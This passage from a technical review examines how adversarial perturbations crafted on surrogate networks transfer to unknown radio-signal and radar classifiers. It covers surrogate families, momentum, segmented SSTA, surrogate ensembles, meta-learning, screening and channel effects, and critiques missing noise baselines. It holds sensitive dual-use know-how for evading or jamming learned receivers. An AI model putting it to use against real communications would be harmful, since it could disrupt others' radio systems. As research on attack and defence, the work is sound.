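The averages over all 72 pairs imply a success rate of about 51% within a family and 41% across families. Family therefore matters on average, but the choice of surrogate matters more. Perturbations from SEResNet, a convolutional network, succeeded on 56% of signals across the other eight networks, compared with 25% for those from DenseNet, another convolutional network.

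The transformers were hard to fool with perturbations made on other networks, yet they made good surrogates. They are not simply robust. White-box attacks succeeded 93% of the time on average across the nine networks, so their average success rate on the two transformers must be at least 69%. The linear account of transfer doesn't explain the asymmetry either, since the cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions. Xing and colleagues think that perturbations made on convolutional networks fit the short stretches of signal that those networks examine, whereas a transformer relates distant parts of the window to each other. That is plausible, but two transformers are a small sample, and they differed greatly as surrogates. Perturbations from Conformer, which also contains convolutional layers, succeeded 60% of the time on average, and those from Swin Transformer 33%.

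More elaborate standard attacks transfer better, but a gap between classifier families remains. VMI-FGSM, which steadies each step using gradients from nearby points, raised the success rate of attacks crafted on convolutional networks to 63% against recurrent networks, but only to 34% against transformers. Its attacks crafted on ResNet18 fooled DenseNet 78% of the time and Conformer 42%. The attack that Xing and colleagues designed for transfer does better.

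Plain FGSM transferred surprisingly well, with an average success rate of 40.5% in a single step, against 43.6% for MIM in twenty. It beat MIM when transferring from four of the nine surrogates. Lin and colleagues had also found that FGSM and MIM transferred about equally well in modulation classification.

Xing and colleagues give the perturbation strength only as $\epsilon = 0.05$, for signals scaled between -1 and 1. This limits the PSR to -23 dB for a steady signal of amplitude 1, but the PSR can be higher for the pulsed jamming types, which have less average power. Xing and colleagues did not test noise of equal power, so some of the 20% success rate against transformers may be due to damage that any interference would cause.

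### Transformers of different sizes

Within one classifier family, a size difference between surrogate and target weakens a transfer attack less than one might expect. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* tested this on a transformer of about 231,000 weights, using one surrogate with less than half as many weights and another with more than three times as many. At an SNR of 10 dB and a PNR of -10 dB, PGD perturbations from either surrogate made the undefended target misclassify about 36% of signals.

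That figure includes errors the target would have made anyway. At a PNR of -20 dB, with a tenth of the perturbation power, the target was still wrong about 21% of the time, so the stronger attack added at least 15 points. The white-box results reported for the same setting imply an error rate of about 63%. By that measure, the transferred attack had roughly 40% of the white-box attack's effect. The larger surrogate was no better than the smaller one.

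The paper doesn't compare the perturbation with random noise of equal power, but the omission matters little here. At a PNR of -10 dB, the perturbation has a tenth of the power of the noise already present. Random noise of that power would lower the SNR from 10 dB to about 9.6 dB, which should hardly change any classifier's accuracy.

### Networks fed I/Q samples and networks fed frequencies

Levels A1 to A4 all assume that the attacker knows the form of the network's input. Sahay and colleagues removed that assumption. They built four kinds of network (fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, and a convolutional-recurrent hybrid) and trained each kind twice, once on I/Q samples and once on the signal's frequency components. The task was easy, with four modulations from RML2016.10a (CPFSK, GFSK, PAM4 and QPSK) at an SNR of 18 dB, and every network classified at least 92% of the signals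 correctly.

An FGSM attack on the convolutional I/Q network at a PNR of 5 dB (a PSR of about -13 dB) cut its accuracy from 99% to 39.1%, but the same perturbation left the convolutional frequency network at 89.5%. In the other direction, an attack on the hybrid frequency network cut its accuracy to 31.0% and left the hybrid I/Q network at 94.3%.

Sahay and colleagues' results were less clear-cut on their second dataset, which had four modulations from RML2018.01A. At a PNR of 10 dB, an FGSM perturbation computed on the hybrid I/Q network cut that network's accuracy from 99.6% to 25.9% and its frequency counterpart's from 99.6% to 40.4%, so about four fifths of the accuracy loss transferred. For the convolutional pair, accuracy fell to 43.8% on the I/Q network and 87.2% on the frequency network, so less than a quarter of the loss transferred. How much a change of input form protects a receiver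 evidently depends on the network it uses.

Transfer between architectures with the same input was also weak in this study. BIM perturbations computed on the other three kinds of network had almost no effect on the hybrid when they were no stronger than the noise. Four easily separated modulations at a high SNR leave wide margins around each class, and a perturbation that points only partly in the right direction may not cross them.

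Sahay and colleagues based a defence on these results. It averages the outputs of convolutional and hybrid networks, some fed I/Q samples and others frequency components, and trains each network on 30 noisy copies of every signal. The simulated attacker does not know about the defence and crafts BIM perturbations on VT-CNN2. At a PNR of 8 dB, accuracy was 22.2% for VT-CNN2 and 90.5% for the ensemble.

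Two comparisons help explain that result. An ordinary ensemble, whose members share one architecture and one form of input, kept only 25.9%, so the attack transferred almost undiminished between networks of the same design. A single network trained on noisy copies kept 47.9%, so part of the defence's success comes from the noisy training rather than the mixture of networks.

A similar ensemble did worse when Zhang and colleagues tried it on all eleven modulations of RML2016.10a. Their convolutional network was less accurate on frequency components than on I/Q samples at SNRs above -8 dB. Under FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.001$ and high SNR, the ensemble's accuracy was nearly 50%, compared with more than 60% for their own defence. They suggest that the analog modulations, which Sahay and colleagues left out, lose useful timing information when converted to frequencies. Zhang and colleagues' ensemble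 also used a different set of networks, so it was not an exact repeat.

The ensemble relies on the attacker not knowing about it. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) note in *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* that the ensemble is specific to black-box attacks, whereas they test their own defence against white-box attacks. The conversion from I/Q samples to frequencies is fixed and differentiable, so an attacker who suspects it can put the same step at the front of a surrogate and compute gradients through it.

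### Conventional classifiers

Some classifiers, such as decision trees, have no useful gradient. A decision tree compares individual input numbers with thresholds, so a tiny change in the input usually leaves its output the same. An attacker can instead use the gradient of a surrogate model.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification*, Usama, Asim and colleagues (2019) trained a network with four fully connected hidden layers on the eight digital modulations of RML2016.10a. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on it with full knowledge of its weights, then gave the perturbed windows to eight conventional classifiers, including a support vector machine, a decision tree, a small random forest, and a nearest-neighbour method that takes a vote among the 15 most similar training windows. They described the conventional classifiers as "equally vulnerable".

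The evidence for this is weak. The paper plots accuracy against SNR before and after the attack, but it doesn't report the power of the perturbations or compare the attack with random noise. Noise might have done similar damage to the tree-based classifiers, as with the random forests that Demontis and colleagues fooled.

Linear discriminant analysis, one of the eight classifiers, also had little accuracy for an attack to reduce. It separates classes by their average inputs, which are nearly identical for symmetric constellations. On raw I/Q samples, it should therefore score not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight modulations.

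### Quantum classifiers

Wu, Adermann and colleagues (2023), in *Radio Signal Classification by Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning*, compared a convolutional network with a quantum classifier simulated on an ordinary computer. The quantum classifier stores the 256 numbers of a signal window in the joint state of 8 quantum bits, which has $2^8 = 256$ components. Layers of adjustable rotations then transform the state, and a final measurement gives the label. They trained both classifiers at an SNR of 16 dB to distinguish either two modulations (8PSK and GFSK) or three (8PSK, GFSK and CPFSK).

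Transfer was strongly one-sided. On three modulations, PGD perturbations made on the quantum classifier cut the convolutional network's accuracy from 96.7% to 43.4%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Perturbations made on the convolutional network had little effect on the quantum classifier, even as their power increased. However, in white-box tests the quantum classifier was only slightly more robust than the convolutional network, and it also failed at higher power.

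Wu and colleagues cite image research which found that attacks on quantum classifiers target robust features, which other networks use too. There may be a simpler contribution from the mathematics. With this way of storing the input, each measured output is a quadratic function of the window divided by the window's energy:

$$f(x) = \frac{x^T M x}{\|x\|_2^2}$$

Training can change the matrix $M$, but the function remains quadratic. Demontis and colleagues found that perturbations transfer better when they come from simple, smooth surrogates, and a quadratic function is much smoother than a deep network. If smoothness explains the better transfer, an attacker could get the same benefit from an ordinary quadratic classifier, without a quantum computer.

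The result also covers only three of the eleven modulations. On those three, the quantum classifier is less accurate even without an attack, at 81.2%. When Wu and colleagues added simulated hardware errors, this accuracy dropped sharply, though the classifier still resisted transferred perturbations.

### Why the results differ so much

The attack's stopping rule accounts for part of the spread. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, $\kappa$ sets how far the wrong label's score must lead before the attack stops. Sahay and colleagues varied $\kappa$ in an attack on a version of VT-CNN2 that takes frequency components as input. At $\kappa = 0$, where any lead is enough, accuracy fell to 11.9% for VT-CNN2 and 36.9% for the ordinary ensemble. The figures were 12.0% and 21.8% at $\kappa = 10$, and 15.7% and 16.8% at $\kappa = 20$. The attack on VT-CNN2 got no stronger, but the gap between source and target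 almost vanished. An experimenter could therefore report partial or complete transfer between the same two classifiers, depending on $\kappa$. A larger lead generally takes more power, and Sahay and colleagues don't list the power used at each value of $\kappa$.

For any attack, comparisons at a single high perturbation power overstate transfer. Once the white-box attack has driven the target close to its lowest possible accuracy, extra power can barely lower accuracy further, while a transferred attack still has room to improve. A surrogate then looks nearly as good as the target's real weights. Accuracy curves over a range of powers would be more informative.

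The highest transfer rates come from surrogates that differ from the target only in their random seed or in small details, such as A1 and the ordinary ensemble. In experiments that cross families or change the form of the input, transferred attacks usually do at most half the damage of white-box attacks. Papers that test a "black-box" attack using only one near-copy of the target therefore measure transfer under easy conditions.

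The effect of training data is harder to assess, because these studies almost always train both classifiers on the same dataset. Atr is the exception, but its attacker still trains on the same kinds of simulated waveform, received through a different channel. An attacker who records different transmitters, with different filters and traffic, would have training data less like the target's. None of these experiments measures how much that would weaken the attack.

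The PNR helps to show which of these studies are weakened by the lack of a noise baseline. For the transformers of different sizes, the perturbation was far weaker than the noise, so the transfer is real. In Sahay and colleagues' test at a PNR of 5 dB, random noise of the same power would have lowered the SNR from 18 dB to about 12 dB. That should do little harm to four easy modulations, since Sahay and colleagues report that their defence performs consistently at SNRs above 2 dB. For the conventional classifiers, the perturbation power is unknown, so the same calculation is impossible. The "equal vulnerability" reported for them could be due to transfer or ordinary jamming.

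## Techniques that improve transfer

Lin and colleagues found that FGSM transferred better than BIM and PGD, and their explanation was that iterative attacks can fit the surrogate too closely. Researchers have since borrowed or invented several ways to reduce this overfitting, most of which change the gradient that each step follows. The reported gains are often large, but many were measured on targets that resemble the surrogates, and few are compared with a noise baseline. To be useful against an unknown receiver, a perturbation needs to do more damage than equal-power noise, even when the classifier belongs to a family missing from the attacker's surrogates.

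### Overfitting to the surrogate

In *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023) simulated three kinds of radar waveform, converted each signal into a spectrogram (a picture of its frequencies over time), and trained image networks to identify the waveform. They crafted perturbations on each of five networks, four convolutional and one transformer, and tested the perturbations on four small convolutional networks. The table averages the results.

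| Attack | Success on its own surrogate | Success on the other networks |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42% | 42% |
| PGD | 99% | 35% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 21% |
| DITIMI-FGSM | 100% | 63% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled its own surrogate every time and the other networks about a fifth of the time. FGSM often failed on its own surrogate but fooled the other networks as often as Carlini-Wagner did. Ma, Zhu and colleagues designed DITIMI-FGSM for transfer, using two of the techniques below.

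In a study of radar jamming, Xing and colleagues tracked overfitting by comparing the surrogate's gradient with those of three other networks at each of 20 attack steps. The cosine similarity rose for about eight steps, then fell, and levelled off from around step 11. They attribute the fall to fragile features that only the surrogate uses.

### Momentum

MIM keeps a running total $g_t$ of past gradients and moves along the signs of that total:

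$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mu$ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to the next step, and clipping keeps the whole perturbation within $\epsilon$. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries gives every step the same weight. Without this division, the late steps would dominate, because the gradient is tiny while the surrogate is still confident in the correct label, then grows once the attack starts to work. Setting $\mu = 0$ gives BIM, and the common setting $\mu = 1$ weights all past steps equally.

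Suppose the scaled gradient for one input number is 0.01, 0.01, -0.01 and 0.01 over four steps. The basic iterative method (BIM) follows the sign of each gradient, so it moves the number up, up, down and up. The momentum iterative method (MIM) follows the sign of the running total, which is 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02, so it moves the number up every time. The brief reversal at the third step, which may come from a quirk of the surrogate, doesn't change the direction in which MIM moves the number.

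On radio signals, adding momentum to an iterative attack mostly recovers the transferability lost through iteration. Lin and colleagues and Xing and colleagues both found that MIM transferred only about as well as single-step FGSM. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Attacks on DNN-Based Modulation Recognition* combines momentum with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each input value. It reports that the attack also works on a black-box modulation classifier and distorts the waveform less visibly.

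### Averaging over altered inputs

An attacker can also average the gradient over several altered copies of the signal:

$$g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x L\big(T_i(x + r),\, y\big)$$

Each $T_i$ is a random alteration that leaves the true class unchanged. The parts of the gradient that depend on the exact input differ from copy to copy and tend to cancel, while the parts common to all copies remain. The method therefore depends on finding alterations that preserve the class.

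DITIMI-FGSM applies two techniques used on photographs, random resizing and small shifts, to spectrograms. At each step it may randomly resize and pad the spectrogram. It then smooths the gradient with a small filter, which takes less computation than averaging over shifted copies, and adds the result to the momentum total. Perturbations crafted on the transformer with PGD fooled the four convolutional networks 28% of the time, and DITIMI-FGSM raised that to 60%.

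Those figures look less impressive given that there are only three classes. If the three waveforms are equally common, a classifier that gives the same answer to every signal is wrong two thirds of the time, and 13 of DITIMI-FGSM's 20 transfer rates lie within about one percentage point of 66.7%. The perturbed images may simply have made each target classifier default to one answer, which strong noise could also do. Ma, Zhu and colleagues did not test noise of equal power.

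An attacker can't transmit a perturbed spectrogram directly because it leaves out the signal's phase. The STDS attack instead perturbs the real and imaginary parts used to compute the spectrogram, and the attacker can convert these back into a waveform. STDS uses plain gradient steps, without momentum or altered copies of the input, and still succeeded on other networks 59% of the time. However, it doesn't limit the perturbation's size, so this result doesn't show that those techniques are unnecessary.

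When Xing and colleagues applied gradient smoothing to raw I/Q samples in radar jamming, perturbations transferred 30% of the time on average, compared with 40% for plain FGSM. They argue that smoothing destroys the phase relations between samples. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Signal Modulation Recognition* similarly warns that mature attacks from other fields do not simply carry over to signals.

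Other attacks average gradients computed from the classifier's internal features. Shi, Li and Zhu (2023) do this for a modulation classifier in *Adversarial sample attack algorithm of modulation signal based on equalization of characteristic gradient*. They replace the gradient at a single point with a local average, because the loss surface oscillates over short distances, and then apply momentum. With the VT-CNN2 classifier and the RML2016.10a dataset, this took 0.58 hours longer than MIM. *Adaptive Whitening and Feature Gradient Smoothing-Based Anti-Sample Attack Method for Modulated Signals* (2024) uses the same kind of averaging against classifiers of frequency-hopping signals, whose carrier frequency keeps changing.

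### Cutting the signal into segments

Xing and colleagues built their own attack, the Segmented Spatio-Temporal Attack (SSTA), from alterations that suit radio. A signal remains the same type if it arrives slightly later, with a different phase or with more noise. To compute one gradient, SSTA works as follows:

1. It cuts the window at two random points, which gives three segments.
2. It shifts each segment in time by up to 2% of its length, moving samples that fall off one end to the other.
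3. It either rotates the segment's phase by a random angle or adds noise with roughly a third to three times the segment's power, with even odds.
4. It joins the segments in their original order and computes the gradient on the surrogate.

The attack averages ten such gradients, adds the average to the momentum total, takes a step, and repeats this 20 times. Across all 72 pairs of different networks, it succeeded on 67% of signals, about ten percentage points more than VMI-FGSM, the best of the eight standard attacks. The gain depends heavily on which families are involved.

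| Surrogate and target | SSTA success | Gain over VMI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional to recurrent | 76.9% | 13.5 points |
| Convolutional to transformer | 52.7% | 19.2 points |
| Recurrent to convolutional | 60.1% | 1.5 points |
| Recurrent to transformer | 42.6% | 5.6 points |
| Transformer to convolutional | 66.5% | 15.1 points |
| Transformer to recurrent | 71.2% | 10.8 points |

Much of the improvement comes from cutting the window into segments. When Xing and colleagues left the window whole but kept the other alterations, average transfer was 47%, compared with 44% for plain momentum. It rose to 64% with two segments, 67% with three and 70% with ten. Rotating each segment by its own angle scrambles the phase relation between distant parts of the window, so the averaged gradient favours changes that work within a short stretch. Xing and colleagues think that a perturbation otherwise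 becomes tied to the long-range structure that one network has learned. The time shift matters less, since noise and phase rotation without it gave 65%.

SSTA improves transfer but is weaker on the surrogate, with a white-box success rate of 85%, compared with 93% for plain momentum. Computing gradients on twenty altered copies per step instead of ten raised the success rate by two more points but increased the time per signal from 0.80 to 1.72 seconds.

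One result doesn't fit the idea that attacks transfer better when their gradients align with the target's. During the later steps, the gradients VMI-FGSM followed were better aligned with the targets' gradients than those of SSTA, yet SSTA fooled more targets. From ResNet18 to the transformer Conformer, SSTA succeeded 59% of the time and VMI-FGSM 42%. Xing and colleagues suggest that SSTA finds a broad region of high loss, where exact alignment matters less. They measured alignment, as cosine similarity, on only 32 signals.

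SSTA probably does more damage than equal-power noise would, although Xing and colleagues didn't test this. At the same $\epsilon$, an attack called FTM, crafted on DenseNet, fooled the other eight networks only 6.6% of the time. Even if all of those successes had been on the two transformers, the rate there would have been 26%, half of SSTA's 53%. Unless the FTM perturbations were much weaker than the limit allowed, interference of this size does little by itself. This evidence comes from simulated jamming signals with windows of 2,000 samples. In a 128-sample window from RML2016.10a, each of three segments would hold only about three to five symbols, so the method may need changes before it suits modulation classifiers.

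### Several surrogates at once

The attacker can also train several surrogate networks and follow the gradient of their average loss, or average their output scores and take the gradient of the result.

The geometry of gradients suggests how much this can gain. Suppose the gradients of any two surrogates have cosine $a$, and each surrogate's gradient has cosine $b$ with the target's. If the attacker scales $n$ of these gradients to the same length and averages them, the cosine between the average and the target's gradient is

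$$b\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,a}}$$

which can never exceed $b/\sqrt{a}$. With $a = 0.1$, four surrogates are worth 4.9 dB of perturbation power compared with one, twenty are worth 8.4 dB, and no number is worth more than 10 dB. With $a = 0.5$, as near-copies might have, four surrogates gain 2 dB and the ceiling is 3 dB. Extra surrogates are useful only if they differ from the ones the attacker already has.

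*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average cosine of about 0.006 between the gradients of its image-network surrogates. The networks differ a great deal by this measure, so larger sets should improve transfer. A momentum attack on four convolutional networks fooled eight other networks 73% of the time, and an attack on 20 fooled them 93% of the time. For the two transformer targets, a family absent from the surrogate sets, the rate rose from 53% to 86%.

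Most of that gain doesn't require all 20 networks at every step. When Yang and colleagues used a random four of the 20 at each of the ten steps, the average was 88%, at a fifth of the computation. Ten such draws use about 18 different networks, so the variety of networks over the whole attack evidently matters more than the number in any one step.

*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports targeted attacks on photographs using up to 64 surrogate networks. The success rate grew with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points, whether from one network to two or from 32 to 64. This growth must slow before the rate reaches 100%. With few surrogates, the success rate varied widely with the choice of networks.

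Liu, Chen and colleagues also found that plain momentum stalled with large sets of surrogates because their gradients cancelled, so they recommend methods that look for directions on which the surrogates agree. Yang and colleagues used plain momentum with 20 networks and did not have this problem, which may be because their attack accepted any wrong label.

Surrogate gradients conflict most when the ensemble mixes architecture families. Convolutional networks and transformers tend to rely on different parts of a photograph. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) exploits this by adding a gradient from the areas that a surrogate attends to and another from the areas it ignores. With basic iterative steps, this raised the success rate over simple averaging from 20% to 47% against transformers and from 28% to 51% against convolutional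 networks. Radio windows have no such areas, so the method has no direct equivalent for them.

There is less evidence from radio. Ho and colleagues optimised a perturbation jointly for several learned receivers, and it generally caused the highest or close to the highest block error rate (the share of messages that the target decodes wrongly) among the methods they compared. They take this as a sign that joint optimisation can beat solving for each surrogate separately and combining the answers. In a simpler test, a perturbation crafted on one fully connected receiver stayed effective against a convolutional one without adjustment.

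### Rehearsing on an unknown target

Meta-learning attacks use some surrogates to stand in for the known target and others to stand in for the unknown one. This trains the attack to transfer before it is used on a real target. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) brought this idea to modulation classifiers in *Spectrum Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Automatic Modulation Classification*.

The basic SFFAA attack searches for a perturbation in the frequency domain, using only the components within the signal's own band (31 of 128 in a typical window) and converting them back into I/Q samples at every step. Only about 1% of the perturbation's energy falls outside the band, compared with a quarter to a third for FGSM, PGD and a universal perturbation. Having fewer numbers to adjust did not prevent overfitting. SFFAA was the strongest of the four attacks overall when the target's weights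 were available, but it lost the most effectiveness when transferred to a different network. The universal perturbation lost the least, probably because it already has to work on many different signals.

Meta-SFFAA starts from 12 surrogates, made by training four architectures with three optimisers each. In each round it draws four of the 12 at random. Three stand in for the known target, and the attack takes 50 steps against their averaged output scores. The fourth stands in for the unknown target, and the attack takes one step against it alone. This single step is meant to correct the perturbation's direction when it has become too specific to the other three. The perturbation then carries over to the next round, for 15 rounds in total.

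An extended version, *Channel-Robust Class-Universal Spectrum-Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks on Modulated Classification Models* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), tested the attack on RML2016.10a. Across five convolutional networks, the basic attack reduced average accuracy to 8% when it had the target's weights, but only to 36% when it was built on one of the other four networks. ResNet-50 was the best surrogate, and ResNet-18 was the easiest network to fool. Against an unseen network, GoogLeNet, the meta-learning version improved greatly on the basic attack and overtook PGD.

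It is unclear how much of that comes from the rehearsal. Meta-SFFAA used 12 surrogates but was compared only with standard single-network attacks, and an ordinary average over the same 12 might have done as well. Only one step in 51 uses the network in the unknown role. Most of the procedure attacks a changing random subset of a larger set of networks, which Yang and colleagues later found very effective on photographs. Comparing Meta-SFFAA with their kind of random draw would show how much the rehearsal adds.

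Meta-SFFAA doesn't meet the harder test either, because GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, like every surrogate in the set, and neither version compares the attack with equal-power noise. However, at the same $\epsilon$, the basic attack's perturbation had about a quarter of the power of FGSM's, so comparing the two at equal $\epsilon$ understates the basic attack by about 6 dB.

### Discarding predicted failures

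*Detection Tolerant Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Automatic Modulation Classification With Deep Learning* describes DTBA, an attack that tests each perturbed signal on the surrogate and discards those likely to fail, without modifying the gradient. Qi and colleagues reported in 2022 that transfer rose by more than 20%.

Deleting failures raises a success rate even if no perturbation gets any better. Let $s$ be the share of perturbed windows that fool the surrogate, $p$ the share of those that also fool the target, and $q$ the target's error rate on the rest. If the attacker sends everything, the success rate is $sp + (1-s)q$. If it sends only what fooled the surrogate, the rate is $p$. The difference is

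$$(1-s)(p-q)$$

For example, an attacker might have 1,000 windows, of which a fraction $s = 0.6$ pass screening. The attack succeeds on a fraction $p = 0.5$ of the windows that pass and $q = 0.2$ of those that don't. Without screening, the attacker sends all 1,000 windows and fools the target with 380, a success rate of 38%. With screening, the attacker sends 600 and fools the target with 300, a rate of 50%. Screening raises the success rate by 12 percentage points but produces 80 fewer successes.

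The difference cannot exceed $1-s$, so screening can help most when the attack on the surrogate is weak. If the attack fools the surrogate 93% of the time, screening adds at most seven percentage points. If the 20% for DTBA means percentage points and all of it came from screening, at least a fifth of the perturbed signals must have failed on the surrogate. If it is a relative gain, a smaller share of failures could be enough.

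Whether the higher rate is useful depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker trying to avoid detection benefits from sending fewer, more promising signals, so the success rate per signal sent is the right measure. A transmitter hiding its modulation from an eavesdropper still has to send its message, and every window it sends unperturbed remains exposed, so it should count successes over all windows.

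Screening also favours windows that are easy to fool, so a noise baseline for a screened attack has to use the same surviving windows.

### Blending in another signal

A perturbation can also be a faint copy of another signal. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Adversarial Attack Methods on Modulation Recognition Neural Networks*, call their version signal-proximal linear combination. It mixes the signal $x_i$ with a second one, $x_j$:

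$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\,x_j, \qquad \alpha \leq 0.05$$

The attacker blends signals from part of the dataset with many partners, records which partner makes the target fail most often for each modulation, and reuses that partner. This requires the target's predictions at the start but no gradients. Guo and colleagues cut a network's accuracy from 94% to 50%, using less power than a random-noise attack. The blended signals also transferred somewhat, but only to networks of similar structure.

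*Adversarial Sample Generation Method for Modulated Signals Based on Edge-Linear Combination* (2025) tested transfer for nearly the same method on RML2016.10a, with $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 0.07. It chose the partners using a network with convolutional and recurrent layers, then attacked a ResNet that misclassified 9.9% of unaltered signals. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the blends raised the error rate by about 30 percentage points, while random noise with the same coefficient had very little effect. This is one of the few transfer experiments on modulation classifiers to include a comparison with noise, but both networks use convolutional layers and the paper describes them as similar.

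The result is puzzling because the most damaging partner was AM-SSB, whose windows in this dataset contain only noise, so the attack largely consisted of adding recorded noise. If the two windows have equal power, $\alpha = 0.06$ corresponds to a PSR of about -24 dB. At an SNR of 0 dB, that would raise the noise already present by less than 1%, yet the reported error rate with AM-SSB averaged 45%. Some of those errors would have occurred without the attack. The rest may be due more to rescaling the signals before blending, which can give a window of noise an offset or a strength that it never had on the air.

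## Unknown signal, timing and channel

A surrogate model approximates only the target's classifier. An attacker that transmits from its own antenna also needs to know what signal the target is receiving, when the perturbation will arrive, and how the channel will change it. Most transfer experiments avoid these problems by adding the perturbation directly to the target's input. Over the air, a perturbation may fail even if the surrogate is an exact copy of the target.

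### Listening from a different place

Two radios in different places receive different versions of the same transmission, so a surrogate trained on the attacker's recordings learns from signals that the target never received. Kim and colleagues measured this effect in a 2020 simulation. The target transmits only when its classifier outputs "noise", so the attacker can label its recordings by observing whether the target transmits. A background emitter sends a QPSK signal, and the target's classifier is a small convolutional network that classifies 16 I/Q samples at a time. The attacker trains another convolutional network on recordings from its own position.

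The attacker wants the target to transmit on top of the emitter, so it has to make the target's classifier label a signal as noise. Kim and colleagues left out the opposite error because a burst of interference can easily make an idle channel look busy. Hiding a transmission is harder because the attacker has to cancel the existing signal.

Every pair of radios has its own channel. For sample $k$, the gain between radios $i$ and $j$ is

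$$h_{ij,k} = K\left(\frac{d_0}{d_{ij}}\right)^{\gamma} \psi\, h^{\mathrm{ray}}_{ij,k}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, $K$ and $d_0$ are constants set to 1, and $\gamma = 2.7$ sets how quickly signals weaken with distance. The random factor $\psi$ represents shadowing by obstacles. The last factor is Rayleigh fading, the random variation that occurs when many echoes of a signal add up or cancel. The formula as printed applies the exponent to amplitude, so doubling the distance weakens the signal by 16 dB. Engineers usually apply an exponent like 2.7 to power, which would reduce the loss to 8 dB.

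The emitter and the target are 1 unit apart, and the attacker tries seven positions.

| Attacker's position | Distance to emitter | Distance to target |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A3 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| A4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A6 | 1.12 | 0.5 |
| A7 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Positions A1 to A4 are all the same distance from the emitter, so one surrogate served all four. The attack's success rate rose with power and then fell, and it peaked at higher powers when the attacker was farther from the target.

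The fall is what one would expect from a cancellation that is slightly wrong. Suppose the perturbation has $c$ times the amplitude of the emitter's signal and misses the exactly opposite direction by an angle $\theta$. The power left over, as a share of the original, is

$$1 + c^2 - 2c\cos\theta$$

With $\theta = 0$ and $c = 1$, the attacker cancels the signal completely. With $\theta = 60°$, the attacker can remove at most a quarter of the power, at $c = 0.5$. At $c = 1$ the power is the same as it was before the attack, and at higher $c$ it is greater. The target's network presumably responds to energy to some extent, although it is not a simple energy detector.

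An attacker with the target's own network could search for the lowest power that changed the label, so its success levelled off instead of dropping. When Kim and colleagues ran the same search on a surrogate, the attack did worse than one that used full power. Like DeepFool, this search stops at the surrogate's decision boundary instead of the target's.

Attacker positions A1 and A5 to A7 are equally far from the target but increasingly far from the emitter. The attacker needs a separate surrogate at each position, and the highest success rate dropped as the attacker moved away from the emitter. Kim and colleagues conclude that surrogates trained on differently distributed signals severely limit the attack.

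A5 is exactly as far from the emitter as the target is, so the attacker's training signals there have the same distribution as the target's. The distribution at A1 is different, yet the attack from A1 worked better, so mismatch alone can't explain the results. The emitter's signal arrives 8 or 16 dB stronger at A1 than at A5, depending on how one reads the formula, and a surrogate trained on cleaner recordings may be better. If so, an attacker should worry less about recording signals like the target's than about recording clean ones.

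Adding hidden layers to the surrogate made almost no difference. With only two labels and 16 samples, most sensible networks probably learn much the same function, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen with eleven modulations.

The study by Kim and colleagues assumes that the attacker has perfect labels, knows the exact channel to the target, and can align the perturbation with the emitter's signal sample by sample. In most tests, the attacker also has the exact signal that the target receives. When the attacker used its own recording instead, success dropped overall and declined as power increased. Kim and colleagues add that echoes spread over time and moving radios, which the simulation leaves out, could further widen the gap between surrogate and target.

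### What the air does to the perturbation

In the linear account of transfer, the rise in the target's loss depends on the angle between the perturbation and the target's gradient. The channel changes that angle. If it rotates the phase of every sample by $\varphi$, a perturbation $r$ that pointed exactly along the gradient $g$ now raises the loss by

$$\Delta L \approx \|r\|_2\, \|g\|_2 \cos\varphi$$

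where $\|r\|_2$ is its length on arrival. A rotation of 60° halves the effect. Beyond 90° the perturbation makes the correct label more likely.

An attacker that doesn't know $\varphi$ therefore wastes many of its attempts. Suppose its perturbation arrives with $m$ times the amplitude that would be just enough at the right phase. The attack succeeds only when $\cos\varphi$ is at least $1/m$, and if all phases are equally likely, the share of windows it fools is

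$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{1}{m}$$

With 6 dB more power than the attack needs ($m = 2$), the probability of success is a third. It approaches a half as power grows but never exceeds it. Real networks are not linear, so a strong perturbation may do better, but transmitting more power is an inefficient way to fix a phase problem.

In their longer study of channel-aware attacks, Kim and colleagues sent perturbations from Sadeghi and Larsson's white-box attack through a fading channel that the attacker had ignored. They tested the VT-CNN2 classifier on RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB, with the attacker 10 distance units from the receiver. When the perturbation power was low, the classifier did nearly as well as with no attack.

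This channel may be harsher than most real ones. The notation gives each of the 128 samples its own gain, and if those gains are independent, they completely scramble the perturbation's direction. A real channel hardly changes during the 128 microseconds of a window, unless something is moving extremely fast. For a narrowband signal without long echoes, the attacker would then have one unknown strength and one unknown phase instead of 128 of each.

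An attacker who knows the channel can make the attack effective again. Kim and colleagues did this by multiplying each sample of the gradient by the complex conjugate of its channel gain, which corrects the phase and puts the power where the channel is strong. This worked much better than the more obvious method of dividing each sample by its gain so that the channel cancels the division, which did poorly.

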